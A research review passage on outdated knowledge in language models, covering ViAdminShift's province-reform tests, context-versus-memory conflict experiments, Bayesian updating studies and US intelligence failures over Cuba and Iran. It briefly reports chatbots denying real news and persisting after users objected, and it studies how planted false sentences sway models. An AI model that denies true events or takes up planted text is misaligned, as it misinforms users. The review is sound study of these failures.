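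A model that never learned the successor's name will also favour the predecessor, so the researchers added a filter. They kept a record for a given model only if the dated question led the model to give the newer name an average probability of at least about 5% per token (a word or piece of a word). The filter kept 28% of the records for the smallest model and 66% for the best, Llama 3.1 8B. Among the records kept, the rate of conflict ranged from 4.1% in the smallest model to 10.3% in Llama.

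These rates are low, given that the models favoured an outdated name in 53% to 54% of all records. For Llama, that is roughly 4,700 records, of which only 596, or about one in eight, met the definition of a conflict and passed the filter. For the smallest model, the share was about one in fifty. In the remaining records, the dated question either left the newer name too improbable or failed to put it clearly ahead. Most outdated preferences in small models therefore probably come from facts that the model learned weakly or not at all. Conflicts may matter more in larger models, which have learned more of the newer facts. The rising rates are consistent with that, but the four models also differ in training data and cutoffs.

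Putting a short date in front of the question made the newer name more probable than the older one in 61% to 81% of conflicts. That rate partly reflects how conflicts were defined, since they include only cases that had already responded to a differently worded date. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42% of the same cases.

The researchers used activation patching to find where in the model the date has its effect. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the dated question and saved these numbers at one layer, at the last word. They then ran the undated question, replacing its numbers at the same point with the saved ones. If the preferred name changes, the saved numbers carried enough information to change it.

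Patching at the best layer for each model changed the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts, and the most effective layers were in the upper part of the network. This is good evidence that the model can produce the newer name from an undated question when only a small part of its processing is changed. It is weaker evidence about where the preference for the older name arises, because the best layer in Llama was the last one. The numbers there almost determine the next token, so patching them comes close to copying in the answer.

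The researchers also shifted the models' internal state in the average direction that a date moves it. This changed the answer in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random shift of the same size. In Mistral 7B the two rates were close, at 29% and 24%.

Heads of state had the highest rate of conflict in all four models, from 6.6% to 23.5%, two to three times the rate for the next-highest kind of office. This is probably because people write so much about heads of state that a model learns both the older and newer names, with years of text about the older one. Only 183 of the records concern heads of state, so the exact rates are uncertain. A conflict also does not explain why ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. The capture happened long after that model's cutoff, so it could not have been in the model's weights.

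Hossain and colleagues say that their rates do not estimate how often users encounter the problem. They compared the probabilities of two names chosen in advance. When they let the base models answer freely, no method reliably produced the newer name. They also had little success detecting conflicts automatically, so a developer can't simply apply a correction to only the affected questions.

### Vietnam's 2025 reform as a test of current models

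*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best evidence on current commercial models. It used an administrative reform in Vietnam to test 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. This made thousands of facts out of date on one day, and official tables give the correct new answers.

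In their main question, Phan and Nguyen take a ward from an old address and ask which province it is in. One version has no cue, another begins with "as of" and a recent month, and a third mentions the 2025 reorganisation. They count a model as knowing about the reorganisation if it answers at least half of the questions that mention it correctly. At least 20 of the 67 models passed.

Most of those 20 models did not use the information they had stored. On questions without a cue, 14 of them gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Six models got every answer right when only a date was added. The service the researchers used to reach GPT-5.5 seems to have supplied the current date, since the model gave it correctly in all seven checks. GPT-5.5 still gave only the old province on every question without a cue.

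A model that could recall the reform did not always apply it to a particular address. When asked directly, GPT-6 named the correct successor for all 29 provinces that were absorbed into others, but it mostly gave the old province when asked about a ward in one of the 29. The same problem can arise after any regime change.

One objection is that naming an abolished district invites the old answer, because the user may want to know where the district used to be. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names, without mentioning an abolished district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the objection seems right for them. It does not hold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, which still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, or for Claude Haiku 5.5, which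 did so for 49%.

Of the nine tested Claude models that have information about the reform, only two of the newest, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, gave the new province alone on more than 10% of the original questions without a cue. They scored 51% and 52%. This strict scoring is a little harsh, because Fable 5.1 scored 2% but named the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers. A person reading those answers would learn the right province, but an address program that kept only the first province named would store the wrong one.

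Where the date appears in a prompt affects how often models give outdated answers. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5. With today's date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Putting an "as of" date in the question itself reduced such answers in all eight models that Phan and Nguyen compared, including a drop of 74 percentage points in GPT-6. With both reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

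This resembles van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a date in the system prompt changes the year a model states and little else, but the cause may be different. A date in the system prompt gives the date of the conversation, while "as of" in the question specifies the period the answer should describe. Phan and Nguyen did not measure verb tense, so their results can't show whether the associative year contributes.

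Giving models a tool that returns the current date did not help much either. Phan and Nguyen tested this on six models, again with reasoning off and no instruction to use the tool. Five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and answered with the old province each time.

Developers can easily add a date to questions automatically, but doing so can introduce errors. The date led two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to place some wards in a neighbouring province when their province had not changed. This lowered their accuracy on wards that had not changed province by about 20 points. Setting an earlier date also doesn't reliably stop a model from using later knowledge. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as if its knowledge stopped at or before the year of a historical event, then asked whether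 the event had ever happened. With a basic instruction, the model failed to hold back its knowledge about 28% of the time.

Giving a model the date can only bring out facts already stored in its weights. When the question mentioned the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 could name the new province for most of the affected wards, but they named the new ward in at most 4% of cases. Rewording the question won't reliably produce the new ward names, so the model has to get them from a document.

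## Experiments on how models weigh new evidence against memory

A document containing the new fact helps only if the model gives it enough weight against what it learned in training. Some researchers test this by giving the model text that contradicts an answer it learned in training, then recording which answer it gives. Others measure a model's probabilities before and after it reads new evidence and compare the change with what Bayes' rule requires. Models resist strong evidence in some of these experiments and accept a single unsupported sentence in others.

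### Text that contradicts a stored answer

Two experiments gave very different results. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a wrong name. The seven models they tested ignored the altered passage and gave the answer from training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer throughout. Models adopted that answer about 96% of the time when they saw no other source.

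Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares the two in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* and attributes the gap to coherence. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. If a passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still mentions the Seine and the Paris exhibition of 1889, a reader has good reason to suspect a mistake. A passage written from the start to place the tower in Rome would contain no such clues.

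This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly, and the two experiments also used models from different years. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) come closer to testing it in *Memory vs. Context?*, where they gave 31 open models a false claim either as a bare sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", or as a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But the passage was also much longer, and repetition alone can have a large effect. When they stated the bare sentence twice, models in the Pythia family gave the false answer 85% to 97% of the time. Coherence therefore probably explains some of the gap between 47% and 96%, but it is hard to say how much.

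Jeripity Venkata also ran new tests on five models, using 450 questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, for example naming the wrong director. In one version, the sentence preceded the question. In a second, the model had already given its own answer, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, with subjects classed as famous or obscure by their monthly Wikipedia views.

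| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When given no other information, most of the models accepted the false sentence almost every time. They kept their own answer more often once they had stated it, especially for famous subjects. Each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views lowered the odds of accepting the false answer by 31% to 40%. The result for Gemini is weaker because it disappears under some ways of counting evasive replies.

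The earlier answer made the model more resistant to the false sentence only when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply. When the user wrote "You said" followed by the model's answer, GPT-5.5 still accepted the false sentence 98% of the time. This resistance may help explain why some of the chatbots in the reported cases kept defending a denial after users objected, since the denial was already in the context. But the version with an earlier answer also included a warning that a new source disagreed, and the version with only the false sentence did not, so some of the extra resistance could come from that warning.

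Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of the cases behind the 98% and 99% figures, the false sentence replaced a wrong answer or a guess rather than a fact the model knew. Llama resisted more often when its own answer was right. In the version where the user restated Llama's answer, Llama accepted the false sentence for 57% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83% of the others. Some of its resistance was sensible, since a few of the randomly chosen false answers were absurd. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

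Llama's pattern suggests that stale priors will be hard to correct. A stale fact was once correct, and a fact about a head of state appeared many thousands of times in the training text. It therefore resembles the famous facts that models answer correctly and are least likely to abandon when given conflicting evidence.

Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge could protect them from planted text. The same instruction would also make an advisor with a stale prior more likely to keep its outdated answer. Because every inserted sentence was false, these experiments cannot measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a true correction.

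### Size, frequency and phrasing

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment on world capitals by Qinan Yu and colleagues, with newer models and five more kinds of fact. Their models ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is partly because small models have fewer facts stored. Without any conflicting text, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so their acceptance of a false author is little evidence of how they weigh new text against memory.

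In 17 of the 31 models, the stored answer also persisted more for countries that people write about more often. The effect vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models. The researchers suggest that these models may have been trained on so much text that even answers about rarely mentioned countries are firmly stored, although their measure of frequency may also match the actual training data poorly. Post-training had no consistent effect on reliance on memory, raising it by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral-3 and lowering it by 13 points in Qwen3.

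Phrasing could reverse the result. After reading a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Those opening words probably lead a model to expect common knowledge. Inserting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93% and lowered a small Ministral model's rate by 39 percentage points.

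A figure such as 47% or 96% therefore describes how a model responds to a particular prompt, not its general willingness to update. Fouilhé and colleagues also gave every model raw text without the usual chat format and allowed only ten tokens for an answer, so their percentages may not apply to a chatbot that reasons before it replies.

### Facts that change

Stale priors concern facts that change, but capitals and authors rarely do. Sara Vera Marjanović and colleagues tested this difference in 2024 with DynamicQA, a set of questions about static facts, facts that change over time, and disputed facts. Augenstein, one of the researchers, reports that altered text persuaded models more easily about facts that never change.

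They measured this with a coherent persuasion score, which estimates how far the meaning of a model's likely answers shifts when it reads the competing text. A model that always answered "Paris" before reading the text and always answered "Rome" afterward would have a high score. Changeability predicted the score more strongly and consistently than the subject's popularity did. According to Jeripity Venkata, the correlation had a strength of 0.27, against 0.10 for popularity. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the score.

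The cause is unclear. The researchers found practically no correlation between persuasion and how varied a model's answers were before it read the text, which counts against two possible explanations. One is that the training text contains several past answers to a question about a changeable fact, so a new answer is only one more candidate. The other is that the score itself is responsible, because a model that starts with one firm answer has further to move than one whose answers already vary. Both explanations imply that the variety of a model's initial answers should predict how far the text moves it.

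Jeripity Venkata looked for the same pattern in his own questions by counting how often editors had revised each subject's Wikidata entry. He found no effect after accounting for popularity. This is a weak challenge to DynamicQA because his questions were mostly about stable facts, and his count included edits to any part of an entry. For example, a film's entry can be edited many times without its director ever changing.

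A more serious limit is that DynamicQA used altered text. Augenstein's group later built a dataset that pairs real claims with real documents from the web, and found that invented conflicts exaggerate how often models disregard the text they are given. Models made more use of documents published after the claim, and of fact-checking articles, which tend to be direct and assertive. This is mildly encouraging for an advisor that reads recent news, but documents published after a claim are also more likely to discuss it directly, so the dates themselves may have had no effect.

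### Updates that are too small

These tests mostly record whether a model gives the old answer or the new one. But a model can raise the probability it assigns to the new answer, say from 1% to 30%, and still give the old one. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in probability in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*.

In one of their examples, the candidates are two favourite authors, Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers obtained the prior from the probability the model gave each name before the evidence, and the posterior from its probability afterwards. For the likelihood, they named the author first and measured the probability of the evidence sentence. For candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they then calculated two quantities:

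$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the log odds. Under Bayes' rule they are equal. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between them, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and conversation. A value of 1 means the observed updates increase linearly with the expected ones, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

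The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. Larger models therefore updated more coherently, even though Fouilhé and colleagues found that they also kept more stored answers. These results are compatible because a larger model can respond to evidence more consistently and also start with a stronger prior that takes more evidence to overturn.

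A high coefficient does not mean the updates are large enough, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would score 1. The slope of observed updates against expected ones measures their relative size. It should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models that Imran and colleagues tabulate. In the earlier worked example, a news report with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raised the probability of a leader's capture from 0.1% to 91%. The same report would raise it to only about 8% with a slope of 0.48, and to about 1.5% with a slope of 0.30.

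The true shortfall may be smaller, because this method defines a likelihood as the probability of one exact sentence, which depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and because random noise in the expected updates lowers the slope. The models were also small and had no post-training, though an earlier comparison by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The coefficient cannot detect a stale prior because the observed update subtracts the prior, so a model that began with a badly outdated belief and updated perfectly would get a perfect score.

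Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied the coefficient to games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the model has to work out from the opponent's choices which of two known types the opponent is. The researchers also used a version of poker and a word game called The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. They asked the model for its estimate and trained a simple statistical classifier to extract one from its internal state.

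The estimates from the internal state began close to Bayes' rule and then drifted away. Their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simplest game and by the third turn of the other two. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates in the simplest game were about the right size at first and too small later. In log odds, an opponent's action should count for the same amount in round 10 as in round 1, so the decline is not explained by the fact that a rational player also changes its mind less as a game goes on. Some of the decline could still occur because a measured estimate that is already near 100% may have little room to rise.

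The opponent's strategy in the simplest game never changed, so holding on to an early estimate often did little harm. An opponent that switched strategy halfway would better test how a model responds when its early estimate goes out of date. The researchers found that the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal state and the middle ones the hardest. An opponent who noticed this could exploit it by cheating only in the middle of the game.

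Forecasts of real events offer weaker evidence of under-updating. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model makes a forecast after receiving news and the current market price, which serves as the market's probability. For events that happened, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market price implied near certainty.

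Yang and colleagues show this comparison only for events that happened, where any caution looks like a mistake. Across all outcomes, caution does not seem to have made the forecasts worse. The five models they feature were slightly better calibrated than the market, with average calibration errors of 4 to 7 percentage points, compared with the market's 7. GPT-5 was also about as accurate as the market overall.

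The timing of the forecasts is better evidence of slowness. Several models beat the market well before an event, but the market overtook them in the final hours, when breaking news mattered most. The models may have fallen behind for reasons other than giving the news too little weight. They all depended on one search agent, which may not have found the latest reports in time. About three-quarters of the events were also sports, where traders can watch the match.

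### Updates that are too large

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) report the opposite error with *AutoDiscovery*, a system that searches datasets for surprising results. A language model proposes a hypothesis, tests it on the data, and states whether it believes the hypothesis before and after the test. In a February 2026 research update, they say the model could not combine its prior with the new evidence by itself and relied entirely on the information in the prompt. They suspect that training to follow instructions causes this.

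They give one example, the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, to which the model initially gave a probability of 0.96. A single example is thin evidence for a general claim. To stop new evidence from replacing the prior completely, their system asks the model the same question many times before and after the test and pools the answers. If it answers "true" 30 times before and "false" 30 times after, the pooled probability is 50%. But the weight given to the new evidence is assumed, so 30 "false" answers count the same whether they follow a study of ten people or ten million.

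Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best option in datasets such as protein variants and reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments and saw the real results. One version of the prompt gave the full chemical names, another replaced most names with generic labels, and a third disguised the options as unrelated words, such as car brands and birds, so that knowledge of chemistry was useless.

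The researchers tracked the models' beliefs by having a language model read the models' reasoning and estimate the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. They then applied two tests of rational updating. The first compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Someone who goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50% has moved a lot but is no more certain, and a pattern of such swings is a sign of over-reaction. The second test checks whether the current belief predicts the direction of the next change. If high probabilities tend to fall and low ones to rise, the earlier updates went too far.

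By both tests, all five models over-reacted in all three versions of the task. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as later. Errors in estimating beliefs can look like over-reaction, so the researchers corrected for them. The models over-reacted even when the words had no chemical meaning, so undervaluing what they know about chemistry cannot be the whole explanation.

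The models also kept choosing combinations close to those already in their context. An intention to explore appeared in 92% of their reasoning traces, and they acted on it, but they rarely picked the most uncertain combinations, so they gained little new information. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and let the models use the data only through a statistical tool, their choices ranged more widely. The researchers could not determine whether this improved the final results, so it is uncertain how much over-reaction hurts results in practice.

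In one dataset, however, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst. A model that doesn't test an option never gets the result that would correct its low estimate of that option. The same models can therefore over-react to the evidence they have and still keep a false belief, because the belief determines which evidence they collect. An advisor with a stale prior would have the same problem if it were too sure of an old answer to search for a newer one.

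### Investing as markets change

Researchers can use financial markets to test models under conditions that really change. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied FinMem and FinAgent, two trading systems that use language models to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. The study ran both systems with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on historical data from 2004 to 2024.

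Earlier tests of such systems often covered less than a year and a few famous companies. FinMem, for example, reported a 62% gain on Tesla from October 2022 to April 2023, when the shares fell by about 20%. Li and colleagues repeated the test and got gains of 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Across more than 100 companies and two decades, the advantages reported for such systems largely faded. The systems were too cautious in rising markets, where they earned less than an investor who held the shares, and took too much risk in falling markets, where they lost heavily.

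A strategy that uses no market forecast can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the systems failed to notice a change in the market. Suppose a fund always keeps half its money in shares. It gains 10% when the market rises by 20%, which looks too cautious, and loses 10% when the market falls by 20%, which looks too bold. The systems also could not bet on falling prices, so the best they could do in a bear market was stay out.

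The dates make a stale prior an especially doubtful explanation. GPT-4o's training text ran to October 2023, so the model could have learned how nearly all of these markets turned out. Li and colleagues gave the systems only documents available before each trading period, but this does not remove later knowledge from the weights. At most, the model may have learned general habits from many markets and applied them everywhere. Researchers could test for stale priors by running the same trading system with models that have different training cutoffs, over a period after the latest cutoff. They would also need to record each model's expectations, as Akke and colleagues did, because these cannot be inferred from profits alone.

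### Conditions that favour resistance or excessive trust

Akke and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found resistance and over-reaction in different settings. When models reasoned at length about real events or academic papers without receiving new data, their beliefs drifted back towards their starting points. In card-drawing tasks, where they had no prior information and each card was weak evidence, they changed their beliefs too much. People in similar tasks over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones.

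A habit of changing beliefs by a similar amount, however strong the evidence is, could produce both errors. In the earlier examples, a rumour with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise a probability of 0.1% to about 2%, and a news report with a ratio of 10,000 should raise it to 91%. An advisor that treated both as if the ratio were 450 would arrive at 31% each time, which is far too high after the rumour and far too low after the report. This habit would fit the over-reaction to a few noisy laboratory results and the reluctance to match a near-certain market price. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments gave the same model weak and strong evidence about the same claim.

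The source of the evidence and the form of the conversation also matter. Models are most likely to rely too heavily on their context when a claim is assertive, concerns an obscure subject and appears without a competing answer. They rely on it less when the stored fact is well known, when they have already answered, or when they are instructed to use their own knowledge. A large amount of evidence can outweigh many of these factors. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues in which models that received 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 4% of the time.

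The sudden removal of a head of state combines several of the conditions under which models resist new evidence. The old answer is famous and was correct up to the cutoff, and the subject is one on which facts change. If the chatbot answers from memory before it searches, its own denial then competes with the search results. Retrieving the news before the model answers would probably be safer, and these experiments offer some indirect support for that order. They don't establish how well it would work, because nearly all the contradicting statements were false. A better experiment would mix real changes from after a model's cutoff with equally surprising invented ones, and count the true reports the model rejects and the false ones it accepts.

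## US estimates on Cuba, Iran and Iraq

Intelligence analysts also have to decide whether a surprising report reflects a real change or a mistake. When they get an important case wrong, their government often orders a post-mortem, a review of what they knew and how they reasoned. Three US failures have left unusually full public records. Analysts missed the danger of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and of revolution in Iran in 1978, and they reported weapons that Iraq no longer had in 2003. Each time, they interpreted thin evidence about new events using an assumption that had fitted earlier ones.

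### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Fidel Castro's communist government in Cuba. US intelligence agencies assessed the buildup in Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), approved on 19 September. They believed the Soviets wanted to protect Castro from an American attack, mainly by strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences. They recognised that installing medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Soviet ships had already begun to deliver the missiles, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

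Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He explained that the assumption came from Soviet behaviour. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and the analysts believed Moscow knew how furious Americans were about a communist government so close to home. They therefore reasoned that putting missiles in Cuba would be the kind of big, long-odds risk the Soviets did not usually take.

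Little evidence pointed the other way. US agencies collected more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were wrong. A reasonable analyst with a low prior and such unreliable sources would have changed the estimate only slightly after a few more reports of the same kind.

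Better reports came in during the following weeks, along with a photograph of a Soviet ship carrying crated bombers, but the agencies did not revise the estimate. Kent's board reopened an estimate only if the subject was important and the new evidence was firm and showed a significant departure from the old judgment. He believed the new reports justified only softening the wording and adding a note of uncertainty. Without a rule like this, his staff would have had to rewrite estimates almost daily. But when evidence arrives in small pieces, each piece can fail the test even if all of them together would pass it. Kent answered that policymakers promptly received the reports as current news, so nobody overlooked them. Policymakers still had to notice for themselves that the reports undermined the official estimate.

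Precedent also justifies less confidence than it seems to. Suppose Soviet leaders had behaved cautiously in ten earlier crises. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate of caution as equally likely, gives a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%, that they would take a large risk in the eleventh. That is high enough to justify preparing for nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida. The American reaction that Kent expected would lower the probability only if the Soviets expected it too.

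In *The Perils of Analysis*, a review for the CIA's journal, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) concentrates on this last point. He accepts that Kent's analysts considered the missile hypothesis. They wrongly rejected it because it went against precedent and nothing yet confirmed it. Smith's criticism is that nobody seems to have challenged the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had also calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were ready to fire.

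Smith suggests that checking the assumption might have led Washington to state its position to Moscow explicitly, though he concedes that this might not have changed Khrushchev's mind. But Kent placed the main Soviet decisions in the winter and early spring of 1962, and President Kennedy did warn publicly against offensive missiles in Cuba on 4 September. By then, a check could have made the estimate less certain but could hardly have kept the missiles out.

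Kent wrote that his analysts missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort from the Soviets having to withdraw the missiles, because it meant that they had misjudged the American mood and his analysts had judged it correctly. This is the weakest part of his defence, because the estimate was supposed to forecast what the Soviets would do, and governments often do things that turn out badly. Smith links the error to a "paradox of expertise", in which the people who know a subject best are slow to recognise a radical change in it.

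The CIA's director, John McCone, disagreed with his analysts. According to Smith, he told a group of senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets would risk installing offensive missiles. He kept this view even though Kent and Ray Cline, the head of the CIA's analysis directorate, disagreed and early photographs showed no offensive missiles. McCone reasoned partly from the anti-aircraft missiles the Soviets were sending, which could stop U-2s from photographing what came next.

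His colleagues knew about that possibility. A cable that the State Department lists as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* notes that the top level of government realised the anti-aircraft missiles could shield later developments from detection. It also summarises the draft estimate, which rated offensive missiles unlikely without "a radical change in Soviet policy not presently indicated". These two points are hard to reconcile, because the better the Soviets could hide a deployment, the less the absence of visible signs counted against one.

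McCone's success shows that the evidence allowed more than one reading, but not that his was the more reasonable one at the time. Smith mentions participants who found his arguments unconvincing, and a scholarly study that finds no general lesson in his dissent. The president's intelligence advisory board was more critical of the agencies. In February 1963 it rated their work poorly for the period before the 14 October photographs and highly for the period afterwards.

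### Iran, 1978

The Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had ruled since 1941 and was a close American ally. In November 1977 CIA analysts wrote that he had an excellent chance of ruling well into the next decade. He fled the country in January 1979. The CIA asked for a post-mortem. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) examined how the agency's analysts had interpreted the information they had up to early November 1978. The table follows the post-mortem's chronology.

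| Date in 1978 | Events in Iran | Conclusions of US officials |
|---|---|---|
| January | Police fired into a crowd of demonstrators in Qom | Religious dissidents would be a more serious threat if they allied with other opponents |
| March and April | Riots and sabotage in many towns | No threat to the government's stability |
| August | A cinema fire killed some 400 people, and much of the public blamed the government | The Shah took the situation seriously, but religious leaders might see his concessions as surrender |
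| 8 September | Martial law in Tehran and 11 other cities; troops killed some 300 protesters | Two days earlier, a draft estimate had rated the chance of riots growing out of control as relatively small |
| Late September | A lull | No immediate danger, but considerable doubt about the next 18 to 24 months |
| 6 November | The Shah appointed a military government | He had waited so long that he had greatly reduced his chance of saving the dynasty |

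Devlin and Jervis traced the analysts' optimism to their beliefs that the Shah would use force if things became really serious and that his opponents would split. The Shah's record supported the first belief. He had survived earlier crises, his army was loyal, and he had an elaborate security service. Most observers outside the government agreed. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a "persistently rosy view" in Washington over several years that he could handle things by himself.

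Analysts believed the Shah would crack down on any serious threat, so they took his restraint as evidence that the threat was not serious. Other evidence suggested a different explanation. The Shah had vacillated throughout the year and had said that his commitment to liberalisation ruled out extensive repression. People who met him often found him depressed and uncertain. The United States was also urging him to use as little force as possible. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argues in Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* that analysts failed to appreciate how much this pressure from their own government held him back.

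A small calculation shows why the Shah's restraint was so misleading. Suppose analysts start with even odds that the unrest is serious. If the Shah is willing to use force, he will hold back from serious unrest only 5% of the time. If the unrest is minor or he lacks the will, he will hold back 95% of the time. When he holds back, analysts who are certain of his will should lower the probability of serious unrest from 50% to 5%. If they allow a 10% chance that he lacks the will, they should lower it to 13%. If they know that he lacks the will, his restraint is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%.

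The same numbers show why the belief could hardly be proved wrong in time. If analysts start with a 10% chance that the Shah lacks the will, his restraint raises it to only 17%, since minor unrest explains the restraint just as well. The chance jumps to 68% once they learn from another source that the unrest is serious, but by then they no longer need his behaviour as a warning.

Devlin and Jervis reach this conclusion without the arithmetic. Almost nothing short of events that shook the regime's foundations could have cast doubt on either belief, because the Shah could refuse to use force one day and use it the next, and a united opposition could still split later. They thought that analysts should have told readers that any disproof would come late, and should therefore have stated less confidence. The two beliefs also conflicted, because a crackdown would probably have united the opposition,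 and the longer the Shah waited for a split, the harder a crackdown became.

Yet nobody at the CIA wrote a paper mainly about whether the Shah would crack down, or about whether his opponents could overthrow him. Devlin and Jervis attribute this partly to the daily routine. Analysts wrote short items on the latest reports for a classified newspaper, where they would have covered a crackdown but not another day without one. Contrary evidence arrived gradually, so analysts could easily fail to notice that events unthinkable a year earlier had become normal. They also had few contacts outside the Iranian elite and did not know what the exiled religious leader Ayatollah Khomeini was saying on the tapes his followers circulated.

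On 11 November, President Carter complained sharply about the quality of the intelligence, according to *Policy Perception and Misperception*. But Devlin and Jervis doubt that analysts could have recognised the extreme danger much before September, although better methods would have improved the odds of recognising it before November. The State Department official responsible for Iran saw the danger more clearly. However, most people who took the unrest seriously had believed for years that the Shah was weak, and Devlin and Jervis suspect that many of them had wrongly predicted his fall before.

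### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, US agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the March 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

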